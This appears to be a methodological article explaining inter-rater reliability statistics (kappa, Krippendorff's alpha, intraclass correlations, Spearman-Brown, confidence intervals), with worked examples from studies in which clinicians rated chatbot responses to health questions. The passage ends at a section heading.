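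Fleiss' kappa generalises Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each category, while Scott's pi and Fleiss' kappa use the category frequencies pooled across raters. The results are usually close, but they differ more when one rater is much stricter than the others.

A team can instead average Cohen's kappa over every pair of raters, as Philipp and colleagues did. This average isn't comparable with one rater's kappa against a consensus. When they compared each physician with the majority view of the other nine, kappa rose from 0.612 to 0.709, although the physicians and answers were the same, because a majority view of nine is steadier than one physician's.

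Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these statistics. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it by disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average difference between scores of the same response. Expected disagreement is the average difference between any two scores in the whole dataset, regardless of rater or response. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two people label ten items 0 or 1 and disagree on four, so observed disagreement is 0.40. Their 20 labels are 14 zeros and 6 ones. Two labels drawn at random from those 20 differ 44% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.40 ÷ 0.44, or about 0.1, which means that 60% agreement is barely better than chance here.

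Alpha works with any number of raters and with gaps in the data. A response that only one person scored does not count toward alpha, since there is no second score to compare it with. If one rater scores 400 responses and a colleague scores 100 of them, alpha measures agreement on only those 100.

The user also has to choose how to measure a difference. For unordered categories, every mismatch counts the same. For an interval scale, which treats the steps between scores as equal, alpha uses the squared gap, so a 5 against a 2 counts nine times as much as a 5 against a 4. In another of Krippendorff's examples, with four observers, alpha is 0.74 if the scores are treated as categories, 0.80 as ratios, 0.82 as ranks and 0.85 as interval scores. Readers therefore need a paper to name the version of alpha it reports.

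### Rating scales

Ordinary kappa is a poor fit for a five-point empathy scale because it counts a 4 against a 5 as total disagreement. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, added partial credit:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average weighted disagreement observed ÷ average weighted disagreement expected by chance)

Quadratic weights, which are common, penalize a disagreement by the squared gap between the scores, while linear weights penalize it by the gap itself. Quadratic weights usually give higher values when most disagreements are small, so authors should say which weights they used.

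The other main option for scales is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which estimates reliability defined as a share of variance. Shrout and Fleiss (1979) set out the standard forms in *Intraclass Correlations*. Three sources of variance matter here: real differences among the responses (R), differences in the raters' overall severity (S), and everything left over (E), such as one rater's dislike of a particular phrase or a lapse in attention.

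- **Two-way, absolute agreement, ICC(2,1):** R ÷ (R + S + E). The same raters score every response, and a difference in severity counts as error.
- **Two-way, consistency, ICC(3,1):** R ÷ (R + E). The same raters score every response, and a constant difference in severity doesn't count.
- **One-way, ICC(1,1):** R ÷ (R + everything else). Different raters score each response, so nobody can separate severity from the other errors.

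The "1" after the comma means that the figure measures the reliability of one rater's score. Each form also has a version for the average of several raters' scores, and that version normally gives a higher figure.

Software estimates these shares from an analysis of variance. For n responses and k raters, it produces three "mean squares", one for responses, one for raters and one for the residual, and combines them:

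ICC(2,1) = (MS responses − MS residual) ÷ [MS responses + (k − 1) × MS residual + k × (MS raters − MS residual) ÷ n]

ICC(3,1) has the same formula without the last term. ICC(1,1) is (MS responses − MS within) ÷ [MS responses + (k − 1) × MS within], where "MS within" covers all the variation among scores of the same response.

Shrout and Fleiss applied the three forms to one set of ratings, in which four judges rated six targets. ICC(1,1) was 0.17, ICC(2,1) was 0.29 and ICC(3,1) was 0.71. The judges differed a lot in severity, so ICC(3,1), which ignores those differences, made them look far more reliable. If a paper reports only that "the ICC was 0.71", its judges' actual scores may therefore rarely match.

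### A strict rater and a lenient one

In an extreme case, rater A scores four responses 4, 5, 4 and 5, while rater B scores them 2, 3, 2 and 3. Rater A's score is always exactly two points higher.

| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.00 |
| Weighted kappa (quadratic) | 0.11 |
| ICC(3,1), consistency | 1.00 |
| ICC(2,1), absolute agreement | 0.14 |
| ICC(1,1), one-way | −0.50 |
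| Krippendorff's alpha (interval) | −0.40 |

The mean squares are 0.67 for responses, 8 for raters and 0 for the residual. Consistency is 0.67 ÷ 0.67 = 1. For absolute agreement, the difference between the raters adds 2 × 8 ÷ 4 = 4 to the denominator, so the result is 0.67 ÷ 4.67 = 0.14.

Alpha is negative only because one rater is stricter, which puts two scores of the same response further apart than two scores picked at random. The two scores of each response differ by 2, so the observed disagreement is 2 squared, or 4. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference between all pairs of the eight scores. Many of these pairs come from the same rater and are close together, such as 4 and 4 or 2 and 3, so the average is only 2.86. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4 ÷ 2.86, or −0.40. Weighted kappa stays just above zero because its expected disagreement compares A's scores only with B's,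 which gives 4.5.

Alpha can be negative because raters ranked responses in opposite orders, but also because some raters scored more harshly than others. Differences in harshness are one possible reason for the negative alpha among the three psychiatrists who disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. The quickest way to check for such differences is to compare the raters' average scores.

The right statistic depends on how the study will use the scores. If a 4 or 5 counts as appropriate, rater A passes all four responses and rater B fails all four, so a consistency ICC of 1.00 would be badly misleading. If the same rater scores every response from two chatbots and the study reports only which chatbot did better, the rater's severity largely cancels out and a consistency ICC is defensible. Shrout and Fleiss make a similar case for ICC(3,1) when one judge does all the rating and the study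 only correlates those ratings with another variable. They were responding to the statistician Bartko, who held that consistency is never an adequate notion of reliability for raters.

Papers often confuse this choice with a separate one, whether to treat raters as "random" or "fixed". Random raters stand for a wider group, such as psychologists in general, while fixed raters are the only people of interest. Ten Hove and colleagues argue that researchers should seldom if ever treat raters as fixed, because people don't read a study to learn about its particular raters. Treating raters as fixed restricts what a study can conclude, but for a given choice between consistency and agreement, the usual formula is the same for fixed and random raters, as Koo and Li (2016) explain in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*.

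*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, August 2026) shows a severity difference in practice. The researchers sent fifteen models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a fictional man who drifts from work stress into believing that the AI is his ally against a conspiracy. Four trained psychology students rated the replies from all 449 "model-days" (one model ended the conversation a day early). The main scale ran from 1 (naive engagement with the user's ideas) to 4 (a settled view that he had a mental health problem).

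Alpha for this scale was 0.761 and ICC(2,1) was 0.820. Three of the four raters agreed closely, with pairwise weighted kappas of 0.91 to 0.95. The fourth gave higher scores, averaging 2.47 against 2.09 to 2.21 for the others, and had kappas of only 0.68 to 0.70 with them. Sterna and colleagues used the median of the four scores, so the fourth rater had little effect on the results. A study using only that rater would have placed the models about a third of a stage higher.

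### When nearly all the responses are equally good

Alpha in the same study varied greatly between models. It was 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which moved from naive engagement to a clinical view within days, but negative for Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These four models never got past stage 1, and the raters agreed about them more than about any others.

This is restricted range. When almost every score is the same, expected disagreement is close to zero, and the disagreement caused by a couple of stray scores can match or exceed it. In the earlier example, where two raters each gave a 4 to one of 30 responses but not to the same one, kappa is −0.03. If they had chosen the same one, it would be 1.00. A single judgement makes the difference, which is a good reason not to rely on either value. If every score is a 5, kappa and alpha are both undefined,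 because their formulas give zero divided by zero.

*Toward safer digital sexual health communication* contains a milder case. Its two raters gave the same accuracy score to 95% of replies and the same completeness score to 86%, but weighted kappa was 0.79 for both. Accuracy scores were bunched at the top of the scale, which raised the agreement expected by chance and offset the higher observed agreement. The study also compared scores for two replies to the same question, and the ICC for GPT-5.4's accuracy was −0.05. Its authors rightly say that they can't tell how much of this comes from bunched scores and how much from real changes between replies.

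A claim of restricted range needs evidence, because it is sometimes an excuse for poor raters. Such evidence includes high percent agreement, a very narrow spread of scores, and higher coefficients when the same raters score a more varied set. A team can get a varied set by adding some responses that are known to be bad, which also helps to show whether the raters would notice a dangerous reply. But the coefficient then applies to the mixture, and a mixture of excellent and terrible responses is easy to rate. Pooling models has the same effect. The 0.761 in the delusions study covers models at opposite ends of the scale, so it is weaker evidence of whether the raters could tell stage 2 from stage 3.

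### Which statistic for which study

| Scores | Who scored what | Main statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no or unordered categories | The same two raters, every response | Cohen's kappa |
| Yes/no or unordered categories | Three or more raters per response | Fleiss' kappa, or Cohen's kappa averaged over pairs |
| Ordered scale with a few levels | The same two raters, every response | Weighted kappa, naming the weights |
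| Scale scores treated as numbers | The same raters, every response | ICC(2,1), plus ICC(3,1) if only comparisons matter |
| Scale scores treated as numbers | Different raters for each response | ICC(1,1) |
| Any of these | Gaps, or raters who only partly overlap | Krippendorff's alpha, naming the difference measure |
| Any of these | One rater | None: inter-rater reliability can't be calculated |

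Whatever main statistic a paper uses, it should also report percent agreement and each rater's average score or pass rate. Together, these reveal most of the problems above. AC1 is a reasonable addition when one label dominates, provided the paper reports kappa next to it.

Large studies often split up the scoring, so their raters overlap only partly. Ten Hove and colleagues warn that researchers often analyse such data as if every rater had scored every response, or as if no rater had scored more than one. They derive ICCs for the situations in between, and these ICCs are an alternative to alpha.

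### Verbal labels

Most papers turn the number into a word, and they take the word from one of four conventions:

- **Landis and Koch (1977), for kappa:** slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that.
- **Cicchetti (1994), for kappa and the ICC:** poor below 0.40, fair from 0.40, good from 0.60, and excellent from 0.75.
- **Koo and Li, for the ICC:** poor below 0.50, moderate from 0.50, good from 0.75, and excellent above 0.90.
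- **Krippendorff's textbook, for alpha:** at least 0.80 to rely on the data, and at least 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

Authors regularly borrow a scale made for another statistic. The table shows what each convention would call four values from this section.

| Value | Landis and Koch | Cicchetti | Koo and Li | Krippendorff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 (kappa, balanced example) | Moderate | Fair | Poor | Too low |
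| 0.61 (kappa, German physicians) | Substantial | Good | Moderate | Too low |
| 0.76 (alpha, delusions study) | Substantial | Excellent | Good | Tentative |
| 0.82 (ICC, delusions study) | Almost perfect | Excellent | Good | Reliable |

The German physicians' agreement is "substantial" under one convention but too low to support even a tentative conclusion under another. The last two rows describe the same scores from the same four raters, but using the ICC instead of alpha raises the agreement by one category in two of the four columns.

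None of these boundaries is well justified. Landis and Koch admitted that theirs were arbitrary, and Koo and Li state that no standard values exist for an acceptable ICC. A fixed cut-off also doesn't account for the stakes, or for factors other than rater quality that affect a coefficient, including prevalence and range. A kappa of 0.6 may be enough to tell which of two chatbots sounds warmer on average over hundreds of responses, but it is far too low for one person to certify that a particular response to a suicidal user was safe.

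Still, choosing a threshold in advance is useful because it stops researchers from deciding what is acceptable after seeing the results. Sterna and colleagues wrote that three of their scales, including emotional support (alpha 0.35), weren't reliable enough to analyse further, but then used the emotional support scores to contrast models that comfort users with models that refer them elsewhere. In their defence, they flagged the weakness, the differences exceeded one point on a three-point scale, and a median of four raters is more stable than any single score. But a threshold set beforehand would have settled whether that analysis belonged in the paper.

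A low agreement value is most useful as a reason to look at the scores. The same raters had an alpha of only 0.17 on whether a model had told the user to stop talking to it and seek professional help. One rater flagged 6% of replies and another 38%, because some of them were counting any recommendation of treatment. The team split the item into two, one for recommending professional help and one for advising the user to step away from the chatbot, and one person recoded all the flagged replies. A second coder then checked 43 replies. Kappa was 0.68 for recommending help and 0.90 for stepping away. Kappa does not measure the direction of disagreements. The second coder was stricter in all nine that remained, so the published counts may be slightly too high.

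For a new study, it makes sense to state the statistic and its minimum acceptable value before rating starts, and to justify that minimum by how the scores will be used. Readers can then judge agreement by the number and its uncertainty rather than by a label such as "substantial."

### Confidence intervals

A coefficient calculated from 30 responses is an estimate, and another 30 would have given a different one. A 95% confidence interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

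The two examples with 74% agreement show how wide these intervals can be. The figures below come from the usual large-sample formula, which is only a rough approximation for 30 responses.

| Responses | Both say yes half the time (kappa 0.48) | Both say yes 80% of the time (kappa 0.19) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.17 to 0.79 | −0.22 to 0.59 |
| 120 | 0.32 to 0.64 | −0.01 to 0.39 |
| 480 | 0.40 to 0.56 | 0.09 to 0.29 |

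With 30 balanced responses, the data are compatible with anything from "slight" to "substantial" agreement on the Landis and Koch scale. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many responses, because precision improves with the square root of the number of responses. Precision is worse in the lopsided column because most of the information about disagreement comes from the failures. Each rater fails only about six responses in 30, so reclassifying one or two changes kappa considerably.

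ICCs from small samples also have wide confidence intervals. By Shrout and Fleiss's formula, a consistency ICC of 0.60 from two raters and 30 responses has a 95% confidence interval of 0.31 to 0.79. Koo and Li recommend at least 30 varied items and at least three raters. They rate reliability by the interval rather than the point estimate, so this result would be "poor to good". Intervals are narrower when the coefficient is high. In Koo and Li's example, three raters and 30 subjects give an ICC of 0.93 with an interval of 0.88 to 0.97.

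The method of calculation also affects the confidence interval. In *Toward safer digital sexual health communication*, the accuracy scores have an ICC of 0.79 with an interval of 0.73 to 0.84. Weighted kappa for the same scores is also 0.79, but its interval is 0.62 to 0.92, almost three times as wide. The wider interval is more believable because standard ICC intervals assume that scores follow a bell curve, and most of these scores are 5s. The kappa interval came from bootstrapping, which resamples the original responses with replacement a few thousand times, recalculates kappa each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

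Bootstrapping is also a sensible default for Fleiss' kappa. *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* shows that the standard variance formula, which SPSS and other packages adopted, is invalid for confidence intervals and gives a replacement.

A bootstrap has to match how the data were collected. Philipp and colleagues resampled whole questions, keeping all ten physicians' ratings of each question together. In the delusions study, the 449 ratings per rater come from only fifteen conversations, and the replies on days 12 and 13 of one conversation are likely to resemble each other. An interval for that study should come from resampling whole conversations, because treating the 449 replies as independent would make it far too narrow.

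Even a well-made interval usually leaves out the uncertainty that comes from which raters were selected. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, observed that existing formulas accounted for the random selection of items but not of raters. Philipp and colleagues acknowledge that the German intervals have this limit, although a panel of ten at least shows how much physicians vary. With two raters there is only one pair, so adding responses only makes the estimate of that pair's agreement more precise.

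## What one rater's scores can support

A single-rater study cannot estimate inter-rater reliability, even through later analysis, because it has no second set of scores to compare with the first.

### Why quality and severity can't be separated

Each score in a single-rater study is the sum of four things:

score = average quality of all the responses + this response's difference from that average + the rater's leniency + everything else

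"Everything else" includes the rater's personal reaction to this particular response and any lapse of attention. When one person scores every response, their leniency (negative for a strict rater) adds the same amount to every score. The psychologist in the 30-prompt example gave a mean empathy score of 4.2. Most psychologists might also have averaged 4.2, or they might have averaged 3.7, which would make this one half a point lenient. The 30 scores would be the same in both cases.

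Personal reactions are just as hard to detect. If the psychologist dislikes advice in bullet points, responses with bullet points will get lower scores and look like worse responses. This is why ten Hove and colleagues require at least two raters for each thing rated. With only one, nobody can separate the rater's effect on the scores from differences among the responses.

A confidence interval around the 4.2 shows only how much the mean might change with a different set of prompts. It would be just as narrow if the psychologist were far more lenient than any colleague. A p-value from one rater's comparison of two chatbots has the same limitation.

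### What one rater can still show

One rater is enough to show that a chatbot gave a bad response, as long as the researchers publish the response. *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes several bad responses from a study of diabetic kidney disease. In one, the chatbot Kimi wrote that confirming persistent protein in the urine takes "greater than 3 out of 3 tests". That is impossible, so any reader can see the mistake without trusting the raters.

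Other failures are harder to check. Doubao, another chatbot, recommended daily fluid limits as low as 600–800 mL without establishing how much urine the person passed or whether they had heart failure or were on dialysis. A reader needs some medical knowledge to see the danger. DeepSeek called an early fall in kidney function after starting a protective drug a "good sign" and gave a fixed range for it. To judge that response, a reader has to know how large a fall is normal with these drugs and when it needs investigating. Two specialists might still disagree about whether the wording is unsafe. The more a verdict depends on medical judgement, the more it needs a second rater. Even when a failure is obvious, it shows that the chatbot can fail but doesn't establish how often it does.

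Researchers can also measure a lone rater's consistency by having them score the same responses again some weeks later, in a new order, with new code numbers and without the earlier scores. Koo and Li recommend an absolute-agreement intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for this, since a rater whose scores all drop by a point the second time has not repeated them.

Intra-rater reliability is usually higher than inter-rater reliability because a rater's stable preferences carry over from one occasion to the next. Suppose 55% of the variance in scores comes from real differences among responses, 25% from raters' lasting preferences for particular responses, 5% from differences in severity and 15% from passing lapses. Inter-rater reliability is then 0.55. When one person scores the responses twice, their preferences count as signal and their severity doesn't vary, so intra-rater reliability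 is (55 + 25) ÷ (55 + 25 + 15), or 0.84. A high intra-rater figure is therefore little evidence that other raters would agree, though a low one is a serious warning. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* also makes the point that researchers can't reasonably generalise one rater's repeat scores to other raters.

Re-rating fails if the rater remembers the responses, which is likely when there are only 30 and some are striking. Standards can also shift between sessions. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026), three surgeons scored chatbots' answers to 50 questions from a German guideline on mouth cancer. In the first round, a chatbot that could look up the guideline averaged 3.80 out of 5 for accuracy. In a later round, after the team had removed citations from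 the answers, the same surgeons gave it an average of 4.78. They agreed very closely within that round (ICC 0.965), so checking their agreement would not have revealed that their scores had risen by almost a full point. Because the text had changed, this wasn't a clean test of intra-rater reliability, but it is a good reason not to compare one rater's scores across sessions without repeating some responses.

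A single rater can also rank chatbots. The rater's severity affects every chatbot equally, so it cancels out of the comparison, but a preference for one chatbot's style does not. In the kidney study, Gemini had the highest median empathy score, 4.6 against 4.0 for ChatGPT, with five people's scores averaged. If only one person had scored the responses, the same lead could mean that Gemini was more empathetic or that the rater liked the way it writes.

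Expectations can also distort a ranking if the rater recognises the source of an answer. The surgeons in Vollmer and colleagues' study could tell with 98.5% accuracy whether an answer came from a model with access to the guideline, even without the citations. The team therefore stopped relying on the surgeons' scores to establish cause and effect.

Finally, one rater can produce hypotheses worth testing. For example, a clinician might notice that chatbots keep giving fixed numbers where the right number depends on the patient. Testing this requires new responses and preferably new raters, because someone who has already spotted a pattern tends to find more of it.

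### The diabetic kidney disease study

Yu and colleagues' study reports reliability both for one rater and for the average of five. The team asked each of six chatbots the same 42 questions once, through their public websites in June and July 2026, producing 252 responses. The questions covered eight topics, from test results and medication to emotional support. Five clinicians who specialised in kidney disease, hormone disorders or diabetes scored every response without knowing which chatbot wrote it.

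The preparation was unusually careful. For each question, the team listed the essential content and any clinically important errors or omissions. The raters had 90 minutes of training, then scored 30 practice responses to five other questions and discussed their differences. The team left these responses out of the analysis. In the main study, each rater worked alone, and the team kept their disagreements instead of settling them.

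Even so, empathy had a single-measure ICC of only 0.552 (95% interval 0.496 to 0.608), the lowest of the six scales for which the study reports ICCs. Accuracy was next lowest at 0.647. DISCERN, a detailed checklist for health information, reached 0.841. Averaging the five raters' scores raised the ICC to 0.860 for empathy and 0.902 for accuracy.

The study collected one response per question, in English only, and all the raters came from the same class of large Chinese hospital. No patients scored the responses, so the empathy figure reflects how clinicians judge supportive wording. The ICCs also pool six chatbots, some of which differed a lot. At least half of ChatGPT's 42 responses had an average empathy score of exactly 4.0. An ICC for one chatbot's responses alone could therefore be well below 0.552, and many single-rater studies test only one chatbot.

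### From one rater to several

The Spearman-Brown formula connects the two sets of figures. Let R be the variance from real differences among responses and N the variance that raters add to a single score, including differences in severity. The reliability of one rater's score is:

r₁ = R ÷ (R + N)

If k raters score independently, their errors partly cancel when someone averages their scores, and N shrinks to N ÷ k. The real differences among responses stay the same size. The reliability of the average is therefore:

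rₖ = R ÷ (R + N ÷ k) = kR ÷ (kR + N)

Dividing the top and bottom of the last fraction by R + N turns R into r₁ and N into 1 − r₁, which gives the usual form:

rₖ = k × r₁ ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r₁]

For empathy in the kidney study, this is 5 × 0.552 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.552) = 2.76 ÷ 3.208 = 0.860, as Yu and colleagues report. For accuracy, it is 3.235 ÷ 3.588 = 0.902. The formula also predicts the reliability of panels the study didn't use:

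| Raters averaged | Empathy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Adding a second rater raises the reliability of empathy scores by 0.16, more than any later rater adds. Going from five raters to ten raises it by only 0.06.

Textbooks mostly present the Spearman–Brown formula as a way to predict how reliable a test would be if it were longer, according to *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula*. When applied to raters, the formula assumes that new raters resemble the existing ones. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the example of two students trained to judge how aggressive children are. Researchers could train more students, so it makes sense to predict the reliability of a larger panel, but they couldn't add more raters if the two were a child's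 parents. Clinical panels fall between these cases. A third kidney specialist from the same hospital probably resembles the first two, but a social worker or a patient might apply quite different standards.

### Quoting the wrong coefficient

Koo and Li say the ICC should match how researchers will use the scores. If one rater's scores will be the final data, the single-measure ICC is the right one, even if several people took part in the reliability check. Researchers may be tempted to quote the average-measure ICC instead because it is higher, and the mistake is easy to make because some software prints both.

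Vollmer and colleagues report an ICC of 0.737 for the clarity of answers. They label it correctly as the reliability of three reviewers' average, and they did average the three scores. But a later study with one reviewer could not cite 0.737 in its own support. Running the formula backwards gives the single-rater value:

r₁ = rₖ ÷ [k − (k − 1) × rₖ] = 0.737 ÷ (3 − 2 × 0.737) = 0.48

Vollmer and colleagues report an ICC of 0.737 for three reviewers' clarity scores, which converts to 0.48 for one reviewer. The published interval of 0.67 to 0.79 becomes about 0.40 to 0.56. As a check, the correlations between pairs of reviewers ranged from 0.48 to 0.62. Vollmer and colleagues call 0.737 "good", but by their own thresholds it is moderate, and 0.48 would be poor. The ICC is low partly because nearly all the answers were clear, with average scores between 4.76 and 4.92 for the six systems. Accuracy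 scores varied much more, and their ICC of 0.959 for three reviewers converts to 0.89 for one.

With enough raters, almost any scale will have a high average-measure ICC. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, one group of 265 people rated the accuracy of the same six items. The single-measure ICC was 0.31, and the average-measure ICC was 0.99. Both are correct, but only the 0.31 describes the reliability of one person's ratings.

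A paper can prevent confusion between the single-rater and average-rater ICCs by reporting both, as Yu and colleagues do. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses*, a study of dental questions with three evaluators, also reports both and gives the formulas. If a paper reports only "ICC = 0.86" without specifying the form, a reader should assume it may be an average and convert it to the single-rater form.

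### How far off one score can be

The standard error of measurement turns reliability into points on the scale:

standard error = standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − reliability)

Assuming a standard deviation of 1 point and using the kidney study's single-rater ICC for empathy, the standard error of measurement is √0.448, or 0.67 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about ±1.3 points, so a response that one rater scores 4 could plausibly deserve anything from 2.7 to the top of the scale. With a standard deviation of half a point and the same ICC, the margin would be about ±0.7, although the ICC usually falls when scores are closer together. The calculation also treats errors as equally likely in both directions, which can't be quite true near the top of a five-point scale.

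Averaging scores from more raters narrows the margin. *Disparities in ratings of internal and external applicants* calculates the standard error for several raters by dividing the rater-related variance by the number of raters and taking the square root. In this example, the margin falls to ±0.9 for two raters and ±0.6 for five.

Comparing two individual responses is even less precise because each score has its own error. If none of that error came from the rater's severity, one rater's scores would have to differ by about 1.9 points to distinguish two responses at the 95% level. Error from severity cancels out in the comparison, so the true figure is somewhat lower. Even so, a 4 and a 5 from one rater are weak evidence that the response scored 5 is better.

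When a study reports the mean of 30 scores from one rater, the rater's lapses and odd reactions mostly average out, but the rater's severity doesn't. Suppose that 0.10 of the 0.448 error variance comes from differences in severity. The rater's errors then add ±0.65 to the uncertainty of a 30-response mean, compared with about ±0.2 if severity didn't matter. Adding prompts instead of raters can barely reduce the larger margin.

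Ten Hove and colleagues note that pass-or-fail verdicts are least dependable when the pass mark is close to the average score. This is the usual situation in chatbot studies that count a 4 as appropriate and report averages just above 4.

### Having a second rater score some of the responses

The most common fix is to have a second person score 10–20% of the responses. *Loose parts play encourages spontaneous science, technology, engineering, and mathematics (STEM) behaviours*, a study of children's play, double-coded 13 of its 60 sessions and describes checking a random portion as widely accepted practice. This practice makes sense for long videos, but the precision of the agreement estimate depends on the number of items scored twice rather than the percentage.

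The table shows the 95% interval for an ICC of 0.55 from two raters' scores, calculated with Shrout and Fleiss's formula for a consistency ICC. Intervals for absolute agreement can be even wider, because two raters provide very little information about how much raters in general differ in severity.

| Responses in the study | Share scored twice | Number scored twice | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
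| 30 | 10% | 3 | −0.84 to 0.99 |
| 30 | 20% | 6 | −0.35 to 0.92 |
| 30 | 100% | 30 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| 252 | 10% | 25 | 0.21 to 0.77 |
| 252 | 20% | 50 | 0.32 to 0.72 |
| 400 | 25% | 100 | 0.40 to 0.67 |

In a 30-response study, having a second rater score 20% of the responses gives an almost useless estimate of reliability, because the interval around it runs from worse than chance to excellent. With so few responses, the second rater should score all of them, which adds only a few hours' work in most studies.

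Published reliability checks have the same problem. In *Using Motivational Interviewing to reduce threats in conversations about environmental behavior*, two observers both coded 13 conversations, or 19% of the total, and the ICCs ranged from 0.36 to 0.91. By the formula used above, the lowest ICC has an interval of about −0.21 to 0.75, so the coding it measures could be anywhere from useless to quite good.

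A random subsample may also miss the responses that matter most. If 3 of 30 responses are failures, a random six will include none of them about half the time. It is better for the second rater to score every response that the first rater failed, plus a random sample of those that passed, without knowing which are which. An agreement statistic from this mixture doesn't apply to the whole set unless the researchers weight it to match the original proportions, but the check will show whether the second rater agrees with the reported failures and whether the first rater missed any among the sampled passes.

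The overlap also gives some information about whether one rater is more severe than the other. Researchers can compare the two raters' average scores or, as Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) recommend in *Intraclass correlation*, compare the consistency and absolute-agreement ICCs. Neither comparison can show which rater is right.

Whatever the second rater finds, most of the responses still have only one score. The single-measure ICC is therefore the one to report.

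### Consensus and borrowed figures

Some teams have their raters discuss each disagreement until they agree on a score. This can correct oversights and may improve the scores, but it removes the evidence of how much the raters differed. Ten Hove and colleagues point out that scores given after discussion aren't independent, so an ICC calculated from them doesn't measure reliability. If a senior psychiatrist persuades a junior colleague every time, the pair will agree perfectly, but the scores will reflect only one person's opinion. Teams can avoid this problem by recording scores before the discussion and calculating agreement from those. They can still use the agreed scores for the results, but to find out how reliable those are, they would need a second panel to go through the same process separately.

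Discussion meant only as practice can also affect the statistics. In Hu, Lai and colleagues (2026), *Performance of large language models in postoperative hip fracture rehabilitation counseling*, three raters discussed the responses to the first 3 of the study's 42 questions before scoring the rest independently. Those 15 responses, out of 210, are too few to change the agreement figures much, but Yu and colleagues avoided the problem by practising on other questions.

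A single-rater study may instead cite reliability from earlier research that used the same scale. The kidney and hip fracture studies show the risk. Each used 42 questions in English, five-point scales for accuracy and empathy, and the same four instruments for information quality. Yet Hu and colleagues' single-measure ICCs in the hip fracture study were all between 0.829 and 0.884, while Yu and colleagues' ICC for empathy in the kidney study was 0.552. If empathy scores had a standard deviation of 1 point, the margin around a score would be ±0.8 using even the lowest hip fracture ICC, and ±1.3 using the kidney ICC.

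The reasons for the difference are unclear. Empathy scores within a chatbot varied more in the hip fracture study, which tends to raise an ICC. The middle half of ChatGPT's average scores ranged from 4.0 to 4.7 in that study, but were all 4.0 in the kidney study. The studies also differed in their raters, scale wording and training. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their raters could probably recognise the chatbots by their style. Shared expectations about a chatbot could make raters agree more.

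Reliability can vary widely even within one project. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* reports ICCs for single ratings of essays that ranged from 0.24 to 0.77 in its test data, depending on the essay topic. A reliability estimate from another study can help researchers plan, especially if they choose a low one, but it can't show that their own rater scored the responses reliably.

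### The case for a single expert

Having one expert read a chatbot's responses is still worthwhile. Suppose a psychiatrist spends a day reading a chatbot's answers before its release and finds one that tells a user to stop a medication abruptly. The developer can fix the problem that week. Recruiting four more psychiatrists first would delay the fix without making the response any safer. If the psychiatrist is wrong, the only loss is the time a colleague spends checking.

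Single experts may also be better at spotting hazards than the low ICCs for empathy suggest. Yu and colleagues' five raters had a kappa of 0.854 on whether a response was safe, and a majority judged 30 of the 252 responses unsafe. These figures imply that when one rater called a response unsafe, another did so roughly 87% of the time. One of these clinicians working alone would have found most of the hazards the panel found, with a fifth of the ratings.

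That estimate depends on the raters' preparation, however. They had training, practice, and a written list of essential content and serious errors for every question. Many of the hazards they found were missing qualifications or precautions, which are easy to overlook without such a list. Agreement may also be lower in mental health, where the three psychiatrists described earlier disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

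The defence also works only for hazards that the expert finds. Others can examine a dangerous response that the expert reports, but a report of no dangerous responses depends on the expert's ability to notice them. Single-rater data alone cannot measure that ability. Researchers can test it by mixing in responses with known faults and counting how many the expert catches.

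## Finding out why expert raters disagree

When two clinicians score the same response differently, the team needs to know why before it can resolve the disagreement. If one of them misread the response, rereading it will be enough. But if they have different ideas of good care, retraining one of them only hides the difference.

In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on how people label data and interviewed ten researchers who run or do this work. They distinguish five sources of trouble, four of which can arise in any panel of clinicians. The examples below are invented, and the remedies are adapted from the paper.

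| Source | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A tired rater overlooks the crisis line in the last sentence | Feedback, rest, a second look |
| Unclear rubric | The rubric doesn't say whether a referral is enough without a disclaimer | Rewriting the item |
| Missing context | Nobody knows whether the user lives alone | Adding the fact to the prompt, or stating an assumption |
| Different standards | One rater thinks a chatbot must always say it isn't a professional, and another doesn't | Choosing a standard openly, or reporting both |

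The fifth is having the wrong people as raters, such as laypeople in a study that needs clinicians. Harvey and colleagues also describe managers who blamed widespread disagreement on carelessness and refused to pay the raters, although such disagreement more often points to a fault in the task.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

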